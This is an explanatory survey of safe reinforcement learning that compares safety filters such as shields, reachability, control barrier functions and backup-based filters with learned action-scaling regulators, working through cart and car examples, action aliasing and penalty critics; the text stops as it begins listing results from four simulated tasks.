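# Safety filters and soft action scaling in reinforcement learning: what each costs in exploration and prior knowledge

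## What is the difference between overriding an action and scaling it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. Engineers use it to train walking robots, drones and driving software, where some errors break things. One remedy is a component that sits between the program and the machine and changes dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. A safety filter tests each proposed action and replaces any that fail. An action-scaling regulator multiplies the proposed action by a learned factor between 0 and 1, so that a risky action comes out smaller.

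### States, rewards and critics

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At each time step the agent observes a state s (for a robot, perhaps joint angles and velocities) and takes an action a (motor torques). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and returns a number called the reward. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process. The agent's policy, π, is the learned rule that proposes an action in each state, either directly or by giving a probability distribution from which the agent draws one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines the return as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes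 distant rewards count for less.

The agent starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities, so it has to explore. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes exploration as trying new actions to gather information, and exploitation as using the best actions known so far. An exploring agent will sometimes do harm because it has not yet learned that an action is harmful. Penalising such actions through the reward helps, but even an agent that only exploits what it has learned can still pick an unsafe one.

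When actions are continuous quantities such as torques, most current algorithms train two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts the return that will follow from taking action a in state s, and the actor improves by shifting towards actions with higher predicted returns. After each step, training moves the critic's prediction towards the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. The same method can predict any quantity that adds up over time, including harm, and a network that predicts future harm this way is called a cost critic.

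Algorithms also differ in the data they learn from. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy with data from the policy's most recent version. An off-policy algorithm can learn from steps that any version of the policy produced, which it stores in a replay buffer. This difference matters when a component changes actions, because the executed action is then not the one the policy proposed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) suggests that off-policy algorithms can learn from the executed action, whereas on-policy algorithms should do better with the proposed one. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regulator for off-policy algorithms, with a replay buffer that holds only the executed action.

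### Cost, and what "safe" can mean

Researchers measure harm separately from performance by adding a second signal to the environment, the cost. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 at every step that breaks a stated limit and 0 otherwise, so cumulative cost over training counts the violations. Adding this signal and a limit on it turns the Markov decision process into a constrained one. The standard problem is then to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected cumulative cost of an episode at or below a budget χ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this form to cost having the same mathematical structure as reward, which lets an algorithm combine the two into one weighted sum and optimise that.

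An expected-cost limit constrains the average cost but not how violations are spread across episodes. For example, over a hundred episodes, a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit for one step in every episode has an average undiscounted cost of 1. So does one that exceeds it for a hundred steps in a single episode and never in the others. A budget of χ = 1 allows both, although the chance of completing an episode without a violation is zero for the first vehicle and 99% for the second.

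Robot specifications often limit the probability of any violation during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of keeping the probability of a collision below a threshold, and stress that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cost. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability within 1%, but it also excludes policies that would have met the 1% limit with rare, long violations.

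The strictest aim is to keep every episode within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how much this differs from limiting the average. The agent has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. With a hard limit of five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with five units of damage. With an average limit of five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About one in six episodes then ends with no damage, and about as many end with ten units or more.

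Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, require a failure probability of exactly zero, arguing that an expected-cost budget permits rare catastrophes. Könighofer and colleagues describe both filters with absolute guarantees and filters that keep the risk over a fixed number of steps below a chosen threshold. They include the second kind because an absolute guarantee is not always possible. For example, a delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough.

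On paper, regulators have as strict a safety aim as filters. Dawood and colleagues set the budget χ to 0. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero rules out even one costly episode, and the expected-cost limit becomes a requirement of no violations. Oh and colleagues describe their own problem as this same limiting case. The two methods differ in enforcement. Dawood and colleagues train the regulator to weigh predicted cost against the loss of action size, and nothing checks the outcome. Violations do occur, and in one of their experiments the cumulative cost was 412 after a million training steps, without any added noise.

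*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) grades safety in three levels, from lowest to highest: encouraging a system to satisfy its constraints, satisfying them with probability p, and guaranteeing that they are satisfied. The regulator is on the lowest level, whatever its budget. A filter can reach the highest level if its information about the system is correct.

### Where the correction happens

The filter and the regulator both sit between the policy and the environment. The policy reads the state s and proposes an action a. The filter or regulator receives s and a and outputs either a or a different action. The environment executes that output and returns the reward, the cost and the next state. Mestres and colleagues contrast this control of individual actions with constrained policy optimisation, in which training has to find a policy that respects the limit on its own.

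A safety filter is a function φ(s,a) that takes the state s and the policy's proposed action a and returns the action to execute. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always returns a safe action and leaves a unchanged if it is already safe. An action counts as safe only if, from every state it might lead to, failure can still be avoided for all future time. A car at full speed ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but it has no safe action left. Filters in practice are more cautious than the perfect one. The filter described by Krasowski and colleagues passes only actions it can verify as safe, so it may reject a harmless action but never passes a harmful one.

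A regulator multiplies each entry of the proposed action by a factor and executes the result, ρ⊙a. The action a has one number for each motor, ρ has one factor for each of those numbers, greater than 0 and at most 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For example, the action (3, −2) with factors (0.5, 1) becomes (1.5, −2), so the first motor does half of what the policy proposed and the second does all of it. In Dawood and colleagues' design, a neural network computes the factors from the state, the proposed action and the predicted cost, which is the higher of two cost critics' estimates. The action does not have to pass a test. The network's last layer is a sigmoid, a function whose output approaches 1 without reaching it, so even a harmless action is scaled down slightly, whereas a filter would leave it unchanged.

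Krasowski and colleagues sort the hard methods by what happens to an unsafe action:

- Replacement discards the proposal and executes something that need not resemble it, either a random draw from the verified actions or the output of a fail-safe controller, which might brake or land the vehicle.
- Projection executes the verified action closest to the proposal. For this the filter has to solve an optimisation problem whenever the proposal is unsafe.
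- Masking acts earlier and removes the unsafe choices before the policy picks. If the actions form a finite menu, masking sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and rescales the others so that they again sum to 1.

Könighofer and colleagues use the word "shield" for a filter computed from a formal safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. They use "pre-shielding" for masking and "post-shielding" for overwriting an unsafe choice after the agent makes it.

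Masking continuous actions requires a different method, which makes the distinction between hard and soft correction somewhat less clear. Krasowski and colleagues linearly map the full range of possible actions into a smaller box that contains only verified ones. This is also a form of scaling, so multiplication alone does not distinguish a regulator from the hard methods. The difference is that the factor in masking comes from a verified set of actions, while a regulator's factor comes from a network trained on past costs.

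A method that changes only the reward neither overrides nor scales the action, even if its name suggests otherwise. For example, *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies each reward by a weight that falls as the predicted cost rises.

### A cart under a speed limit

Suppose a cart moves along a frictionless track at 0.8 m/s, under a speed limit of 1.0 m/s. Its action is an acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s², held for 0.1 s, so each unit of acceleration changes the speed by 0.1 m/s. The policy outputs 3, which would bring the cart to 1.1 m/s. Any acceleration up to 2 keeps the cart within the limit, and is also safe in the longer-term sense because the cart can always stop accelerating at the next step.

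| Correction | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.10 | No |
| Projection | 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Replacement by full braking | −4 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Continuous masking | 1.5 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Regulator, factor 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Regulator, factor 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.04 | No |

Projection reduces the acceleration only as much as necessary, which brings the cart exactly to the speed limit. This leaves no margin for error, so the filter needs an accurate estimate of the current speed and of how an acceleration of 2 will change it. Full braking halves the cart's speed, even though accelerating less would have been enough to stay within the limit.

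The masking row follows from the method of Krasowski and colleagues, which requires the box of verified actions to have the same centre as the full range. The safe accelerations run from −4 to 2, so the largest box centred on zero that fits inside them runs from −2 to 2. Masking therefore halves every action in this state. The proposal of 3 becomes 1.5, as it would under a regulator with a factor of 0.5, and full braking shrinks from −4 to −2 even though it was safe.

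The regulator could have kept the cart within the limit by scaling the action by any factor up to two thirds. A filter that is given the speed, the limit and the length of a time step can calculate that maximum. The regulator relies only on its trained network and the predictions of its cost critics. If those predictions are somewhat too low in this state, the factor may well be 0.8. The cart then reaches 1.04 m/s and exceeds the limit, because no further check prevents it.

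Every correction in the table, including the regulator's, changes the 3 that the policy proposed. Dawood and colleagues nevertheless see a difference in kind between external safety filters and a regulator. They write that the filters "override actions and require prior system knowledge". In their account, a regulator preserves exploration by smoothly scaling the policy's own action, and it learns from costs observed during training, without prior knowledge of the system's dynamics.

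## What must a safety filter know about the system?

A safety filter rejects actions based on a forecast of what they would lead to. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 m/s². At speed v the car needs v²/16 metres to stop, here 6.25 metres, so it does not have to brake yet. A filter that has the distance, speed and braking strength can wait until 6.25 metres remain and then brake fully. On a wet road, the brakes might deliver only 6 m/s². If the filter still assumed 8 m/s², it would start braking at 6.25 metres and the car would hit the wall at 5 m/s.

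In most filters with a guarantee, the forecast comes from a model that an engineer wrote beforehand. Some filters learn the forecast from data, and their guarantee weakens or disappears.

### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank to explain how to build a shield. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and must learn to keep the water warm using little energy. Building the shield requires a specification and an abstraction, but not knowledge of how energy use depends on the water level, which is unknown.

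The specification defines what must never happen. Engineers write it in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". For example, G(level > 0) means that the tank never runs dry. The level must also stay below 100 litres, and the valve must hold its setting for three seconds after each time it opens or closes, to limit wear.

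The abstraction is a finite model of what can happen after each action, but not how likely each outcome is. For the tank, it specifies only that each second between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in.

A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. Each of the 602 positions in the tank's game records the water level and how long ago the valve last moved. The agent chooses an action, and the environment may then produce any outcome the abstraction allows.

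The program then lists the positions that break the specification. It adds every position from which the environment can force the game into a listed one, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The remaining positions form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome stays inside it. Könighofer and colleagues note that the search takes time proportional to the size of the game, and that current methods handle models with billions of states.

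The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres might flow in and none flow out. To keep the tank from running dry, the shield opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the specification in any environment the abstraction covers. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if allowing it would risk a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. A vague abstraction covers more environments, so the shield blocks more actions. When the tank is nearly empty, for example, the shield blocks closing the valve, even though the level might well have stayed the same.

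The proof depends on the abstraction being right. If an observation contradicts the abstraction, the agent wins the game by definition, and the shield permits every action from then on. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot correct a vision system that misclassifies an obstacle, because the shield receives only the label.

A shield that limits the probability of failure rather than ruling failure out also needs the probability of each outcome. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe in this setting if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of failure over the next h steps at or below a threshold ε.

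This guarantee does not keep the total probability of failure within ε. In the paper's four-step example, ε is 0.1, and at each step the agent can choose between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The shield permits the risky action every time because the agent could choose the harmless one at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

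### Reachability

A car's position and speed are continuous, so there is no finite list of positions to search. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the same backward calculation with a function. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to failure in state x, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for states that have already failed. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as safely as possible from x onwards. In discrete time it satisfies

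V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), maxₐ V(f(x, a)) },

where f(x, a) is the state that follows from action a. If wind or other disturbances can push the system off course, the calculation takes the worst disturbance after each action.

For the car, V is the distance left after it brakes to a halt, which is 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 metres. At 20 m/s the car would need 25 metres to stop, so V would be negative long before the collision. The states with V ≥ 0 make up the largest safe set. The perfect filter of the previous section passes every action that leads to a state with V ≥ 0 and replaces any other action with the one that leads to the highest V.

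To compute V, a program needs the dynamics f for every state and action, a bound on the disturbances and a description of failure. It usually stores V on a grid. With 50 points for each state variable and 4 bytes per value, a system with four variables takes 25 megabytes, six take about 62 gigabytes, and seven take about 3 terabytes. Grids are therefore practical only up to about six variables, but a drone's position, orientation and velocities make up twelve.

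Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe reachability as rigorous but too computationally demanding to use in real time on high-dimensional nonlinear systems. They use it to compute the largest safe set for a vehicle with four state variables, then compare how much of that set is recovered by filters that need less computation. Neural networks can approximate V in larger systems, as in the learned filters of Oh and colleagues.

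### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid because an engineer supplies a function h that already separates safe states from unsafe ones. The safe set contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, consider systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is the drift that occurs without any action, and g describes how the action u adds to it. The function h qualifies if, in every safe state, some action satisfies

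∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The sum of the first two terms is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore allows h to fall while the margin is large, limits it to a slower fall as the margin shrinks, and prevents any further fall at the boundary.

The filter executes the action closest to the proposed action k(x) that meets the condition:

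minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the inequality above.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, and computers solve it quickly.

For the car, h can be the distance left after full braking, d − v²/16. When d is 10 metres and v is 10 m/s, h is 3.75 metres. With α(h) = h, the condition requires the car to brake at 5 m/s² or more. With α(h) = 4h, the engineer lets the car use up its margin faster, and the condition permits any acceleration up to 4 m/s². Both choices require full braking when h reaches zero.

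Finding h is the hard part. The function that works already includes the car's stopping distance. The distance to the wall alone fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the action, so once the car is close and fast, no amount of braking satisfies the condition. Kim and colleagues say that constructing a function that works for nonlinear systems with limited actuators is the main difficulty of the method.

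Several constraints can also conflict, so Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues assume that the quadratic program has a solution in every state of interest. Their contribution is a faster way to compute the action, because solving a quadratic program at every step is too slow for the many parallel simulations that reinforcement learning often runs. They divide the state space into regions according to which constraints bind, and derive an explicit formula for the action in each region. The number of possible regions doubles with every added constraint, so their implementation checks whether the system is still in its current region and calls the solver only when it has left.

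The filter guarantees that the state never leaves the set where h ≥ 0, provided the system follows the dynamics in the formula. For the car, those dynamics include the strength of the brakes.

### Predictive safety filters

Without a usable h, a filter can look for a safe plan from the current state alone. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tests this approach on a small quadrotor. It assumes a nominal model f̄ and a bounded set W of errors, so that the true next state is f̄(x, u) + w for some w in W. The filter also needs a terminal set that respects all the limits, and a backup controller that keeps the system inside that set for ever, whichever errors in W occur.

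At every time step, the filter searches for a sequence of H actions that satisfies two requirements for all possible errors. The system has to stay within its limits throughout, and it has to be in the terminal set at the end. Among the sequences that qualify, the filter picks the one that minimises

Σⱼ w(j) ‖π(zⱼ) − uⱼ‖², summed over the first M steps,

where zⱼ is the predicted state, π(zⱼ) is the action the policy would propose there, uⱼ is the planned action and w(j) is a weight. With M = 1, only the present action counts. A larger M also takes later corrections into account, for which the filter has to estimate the policy's future proposals. The filter executes the first action of the plan and then starts again from the new state.

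If a valid plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the filter can follow the rest of the current plan and then use the backup controller. This property, called recursive feasibility, means that the filter cannot run out of safe actions as long as it starts with a valid plan. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore draw starting states at random until the search finds a valid plan from one of them.

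An error set W that is too large makes the filter interfere needlessly, but one that is too small voids the guarantee, usually without any warning. If the model of the cart with the 1.0 m/s speed limit can be wrong by up to 0.01 m/s at each step, the actual speed after ten steps may be 0.1 m/s above the prediction, so the planned speed cannot exceed 0.9 m/s by then. This filter needs less preparation than most others but more computing while the system runs.

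### Backup-based filters

Searching over all sequences of actions is slow. Backup-based filters search over far fewer by fixing an escape manoeuvre, such as pulling into an empty lane, in advance. An engineer supplies this manoeuvre, called the backup policy, along with a model of the system and a terminal set of states in which the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. Kim and colleagues compare three such filters.

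Model predictive shielding simulates the agent's policy for one control interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the terminal set, the system executes the agent's action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, which is safe because the previous check covered this manoeuvre.

The gatekeeper filter runs the same simulation for many switching times and finds the longest period the agent's policy can continue before the backup has to start. As long as its search includes a switch after one interval, gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

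A backup control barrier function uses the backup policy only to define the safe set, the states from which the backup manoeuvre would succeed. It then solves a quadratic program to find the nearest action that keeps the system in that set.

In one simulation, a robot has to cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drives into a pocket in the side wall. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for one pass and then went on to the goal, and the original controller was in charge for 87.5% of the steps. That share fell to 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with the backup control barrier function, and with both the robot kept retreating and never reached the goal. These are averages over only five trials, but the cause is clear enough. The other two filters check whether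 an escape would work almost immediately, even when carrying on for a few seconds would lead to a better place to escape from.

Gatekeeper needs a longer forecast. In the hallway, its search covers up to 10 seconds of normal driving and 12 seconds of backup, so it has to predict the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. It also assumes that the policy's future actions are known. An exploring agent acts partly at random and changes its policy as it learns, so a long certificate may no longer describe what the agent will do. This is less of a problem for model predictive shielding, which only needs the action for the next interval.

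Kim and colleagues point out that all three filters depend on the model's accuracy and the backup policy's quality. A poor backup policy can rescue the system from fewer states, so the filter interferes more often.

### How much of the model can a filter learn?

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the model with a prediction one step ahead. Their safety layer predicts only the quantity under a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. If c(s) is its present value, the prediction for the next step is

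c(s) + g(s)ᵀa,

where a small neural network computes the vector g(s), which gives the effect of each component of the action a. The prediction is linear in a, so the nearest action that keeps it at or below a limit C has a simple formula:

a* = a − λg(s), with λ = max{0, (c(s) + g(s)ᵀa − C) / g(s)ᵀg(s)}.

The formula assumes that only one constraint binds at a time. In the cart example, c is 0.8, C is 1.0 and g is 0.1. A proposed acceleration of 3 gives λ = 10 and an executed acceleration of 2, the same as exact projection. If the network had learned g = 0.08 instead, the layer would execute an acceleration of 2.5 and the cart would reach 1.05 m/s, above the limit of 1.0.

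Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries. They then trained a policy with the safety layer in place. They ran an evaluation episode after every training episode, using ten random seeds per task, and none ended in a violation. When they instead penalised violations through the reward, many still occurred in every task, however they tuned the penalty.

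The count of zero violations excludes data collection. The random episodes used to collect data ended when the agent crossed a boundary, so the network's training data came partly from failures. In a real plant, Dalal and colleagues expect a cautious fallback controller to take over at a conservative limit, before any damage occurs. Data collection can then be harmless, but only if someone has already built a controller that keeps the plant safe.

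A layer that looks only one step ahead also needs a safety margin, which an engineer has to set. The car at 10 m/s covers 1 metre in a tenth of a second, and full braking shortens that by only 4 centimetres, so a layer that reacts only when the next step would reach the wall acts far too late. Dalal and colleagues started corrections 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide, which was enough for their spaceship. Choosing such a margin requires some idea of how fast the system can stop. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly criticise safety layers because they try to prevent a violation at the next step but guarantee nothing about later ones.

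Dalal and colleagues also found that when they held one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the data more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. The layer relies on predictions of what happens when the action changes, so the variety of the data matters more than the average error.

A learned model can also replace the engineer's model in a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) take this approach for continuous systems in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Error in the learned model adds to the risk. If a shield permits actions with an estimated failure probability of up to 5%, and the estimate can be 3 percentage points too low, the true risk may be as high as 8%. A guarantee about the real system therefore requires a bound on the model's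 error.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) models the system with a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is large where there are few data, so a filter can use it to be more conservative in unfamiliar states. However, the uncertainty estimate depends on assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves.

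A safety filter can also learn the safety value directly, without a dynamics model. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) trains a second agent only to stay safe. This agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each safe step, higher further from danger, and a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) if it enters the unsafe region at time t. Dividing by γᵗ keeps discounting from shrinking the penalty for a distant failure. With γ = 0.99, the rewards before a failure add up to less than 100, while the discounted penalty is always at least 100. States from which failure is unavoidable therefore have negative values, and safe states have positive ones.

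The filter executes the task policy's action if that action's learned safety value is above a threshold, and otherwise the action with the highest safety value. Sue and colleagues prove that a threshold of zero keeps the system safe if the learned values are exactly optimal. They state that this guarantee does not hold for the approximate values that training produces, so they raise the threshold. In a simulated car-steering task, they found a threshold of 67.38 by trial and error. With that threshold, the filter kept every test episode safe with the task policy trained alongside it, and an average of 98.8% of episodes with a different policy that chose its actions partly at random.

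The safety agent learns which states are dangerous by entering them, so it needs violations during training instead of a model. Sue and colleagues could not accept such violations in their physical experiment, which used a silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its wires. They recorded random movements of the limb, fitted a simulator to the recordings and trained the filter there. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, and the limb was supposed to stay within 30 degrees. The filter kept the limb within that limit during a fixed sequence of commands, but only with a threshold of 90, which they describe as very conservative. Their method is model-free in that the filter acts without using a model, but in this experiment it still needed one for training.

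Dawood and colleagues' claim that external filters require prior system knowledge is too broad. It holds for filters with firm guarantees, though even there the required knowledge can be as little as the flow limits of a water tank. The filters of Dalal and colleagues and of Sue and colleagues override actions without an engineer having to specify the system's dynamics. They are the fairer comparison for a regulator, because they too learn from recorded costs and lack a guarantee.

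| Method | Knowledge needed | Where it comes from | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Specification; finite model of all possible outcomes | Engineer | No violation in any environment the model covers | An outcome missing from the model; a mislabelled observation |
| Probabilistic shield | The same, plus the probability of each outcome | Engineer or data | After each permitted action, the risk over h steps can still be kept to ε | Probabilities that are too low; taking permitted risks repeatedly |
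| Reachability | Full dynamics; bound on disturbances; definition of failure | Engineer, then computation in advance | No failure from any state in the largest safe set | Wrong dynamics; a disturbance beyond the bound |
| Control barrier function | Dynamics; a function h that respects the actuators' limits | Engineer, sometimes with offline data | The state stays where h ≥ 0 | Wrong dynamics; a state in which no available action meets the condition |
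| Predictive safety filter | Nominal model; error bound; terminal set and backup controller | Engineer | Limits hold at all future steps if a valid plan exists at the start | A model error beyond the bound |
| Backup-based filter | Model; backup policy; terminal set; forecast of moving obstacles | Engineer | A safe escape is always available | A wrong model or forecast along the escape path |
| Safety layer of Dalal and colleagues | Limits and margin; effect of an action one step ahead | Engineer for the limits and margin; random-action data for the rest | None | A misjudged effect; a margin too short for stopping |
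| Approximate model-based shielding | Model accurate enough to estimate risk | Learned from data | Probabilistic | A model that underestimates the risk |
| Model-free filter of Sue and colleagues | Failure signal; distance to danger; threshold | Violations during training, or a simulator | Only if the learned values are exactly optimal | Safety values that are too high; a threshold that is too low |

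## What does overriding actions do to exploration and learning?

A filter with the right information keeps an exploring agent out of danger, but it also changes what the agent can learn. When the filter overrides an action, the environment responds to the replacement, while the learning algorithm is meant to improve the action the agent proposed.

### Action aliasing

The cart in the earlier example moves at 0.8 m/s under a limit of 1.0 m/s, and its highest safe acceleration is 2 m/s². If the policy proposes 2.5, 3 or 4 m/s², a projection filter reduces any of these to 2. The cart reaches 1.0 m/s and earns the same reward each time, so the outcome doesn't show which proposal was better. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Multiplying the proposals by 0.5 would give 1.25, 1.5 and 2, which are still different actions.

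Aliasing also makes exploration less varied than the proposals. If the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, about 84% of them are above 2, so the cart accelerates at exactly 2 m/s² on roughly five steps out of six and tries gentler accelerations only on the rest.

For actions with several components, Markgraf and colleagues describe aliasing with a normal cone. Let b be an action on the boundary of the set of safe actions. The normal cone at b contains the directions that point straight out of that set:

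N(b) = {n : nᵀ(a − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action a}.

The inequality means that no safe action lies further in direction n than b does. Therefore, b is the nearest safe action to every unsafe proposal b + ζn, with ζ > 0 and n in N(b). The filter executes b for all of these proposals, so they lead to the same next state and reward. The result assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This makes the nearest safe action unique.

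For the cart, b is 2 and the cone contains every n ≥ 0, so all proposed accelerations above 2 are aliased. With two action components, which proposals alias depends on the shape of the safe set. Suppose the safe thrusts for a pair of rotors form a rectangle. Beyond one side, proposals alias only along lines perpendicular to that side, so moving parallel to it still changes the executed action. Beyond a corner, the cone covers a quarter of all directions, and the filter maps every proposal in that region to the corner.

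### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

A projection filter can connect to the learning algorithm in two ways. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the algorithm needs no changes, and the critic predicts the return of the proposed action, including the filter's effect on it. If the filter is the last layer of the policy network, the critic predicts the return of the executed action, and training has to calculate how that action changes when the proposed action changes. Aliasing causes problems in both cases, but at different points in the calculation.

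Suppose the best acceleration for the cart is actually 1, because it has to stop soon, and the policy currently proposes 3. An actor that outputs a single action rather than a probability distribution improves by following the slope of the critic:

∇θ J = E[∇θ π(s) · ∇ₐ q(s, a)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the expected return and q for the critic's prediction. With the filter in the environment, every proposal from 2 to 4 leads to the same return, so an accurate critic is flat over that range. Its slope at 3 is zero, and the update leaves the policy at 3. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

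With the filter in the policy, the critic only has to evaluate executed actions, and its slope at 2 correctly indicates that a lower acceleration would be better. The update also has to pass through the filter φ, however, which adds a factor in the middle:

∇θ J = E[∇θ π(s) · ∇ₐ φ(s, a) · ∇q(s, φ(s, a))].

Moving the proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the executed action at 2, so the middle factor is zero and the critic's information doesn't reach the policy. When the action has several components, this factor is a matrix, the Jacobian of the filter. Aliasing makes it rank-deficient, so some changes in the proposal have no effect on the output. If the proposal lies beyond a side of the rectangle of safe thrusts, the Jacobian has rank 1 instead of 2, and if it lies beyond a corner, the rank is 0 and the policy does not change.

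Markgraf and colleagues expect learning to suffer more when training differentiates through the filter than when it relies on a critic to learn the filter's effect. Differentiating through the filter uses the filter's own Jacobian, so the loss of gradient information is certain. A critic is fitted to samples, and its errors can leave a slope where the true values are flat, so an imperfect critic may be more useful than a perfect one.

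The filter can be treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. Either way, the agent proposes an action based on the state, the filter produces the action that is executed, and that action leads to a reward and a next state. Markgraf and colleagues use this to prove that the best achievable return from every state is the same in both cases. Their theorem does not compare filtered with unfiltered training, but Oh and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect filter can still achieve the best safe return.

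For algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), even the individual updates are identical. A2C samples its proposed actions from a probability distribution and trains a critic to predict the return from the state alone. After each batch of experience, it makes a proposed action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than the critic predicted. This update uses the rewards, the states and the probability of the proposed action, which are the same in both arrangements, and it does not use the filter's Jacobian. Training from the same initial parameters therefore produces the same policy.

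Aliasing still affects A2C, because all aliased proposals have the same expected result. The algorithm can improve only by comparing them with proposals inside the safe set. If the cart's policy has drifted to a mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, almost none of its proposals are inside that set.

### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes the action, most often the squared size of the correction:

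r − w‖a − φ(s, a)‖²,

where the weight w sets how much corrections matter. At weight 1, the cart's proposals of 2.5, 3 and 4 incur penalties of 0.25, 1 and 4. The three now have different consequences, and the critic's slope points back towards 2. Once the policy proposes less than 2, aliasing ends and the ordinary reward can guide it to 1.

A penalty in the reward does not help when the filter is the last layer of the policy, because the zeros in the filter's Jacobian still block the gradient. The established alternative is to add the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This term accounts only for the present step, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary, so the policy may settle at the boundary, 2, and never reach 1.

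Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, a second network that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties for a proposed action. The actor is updated using this network's gradient, which does not pass through the filter. Because the prediction covers later steps, it can steer the actor towards actions well inside the safe set. For example, if the cart accelerates at 2 now, it cannot accelerate at the next step, and proposing 3 again would incur a penalty of 9. If it accelerates at 1 now, the same proposal would incur a penalty of only 4.

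It is less clear whether the penalty also distorts the task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy under a filter never proposes an action that needs correcting, so its penalty is zero and it should remain optimal. They add that the penalty's weight still affects the result in practice. One reason is random exploration. A policy with a mean action of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 exceeds the cart's limit half the time and incurs an average penalty of 0.125 per step at weight 1. Lowering the mean reduces that penalty, even if 2 was the best action. The distortion should therefore be largest in tasks where the best safe action lies on the boundary.

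### Results in four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements with A2C and with TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose actor outputs a single action. They used four tasks:

- balancing a pendulum upright
- holding a quadrotor at a fixed position in a vertical plane
- steering a point-shaped robot, the seeker, around obstacles to a goal
- running a battery and a heat pump in a building, with the aims of a steady indoor temperature and a low electricity bill.

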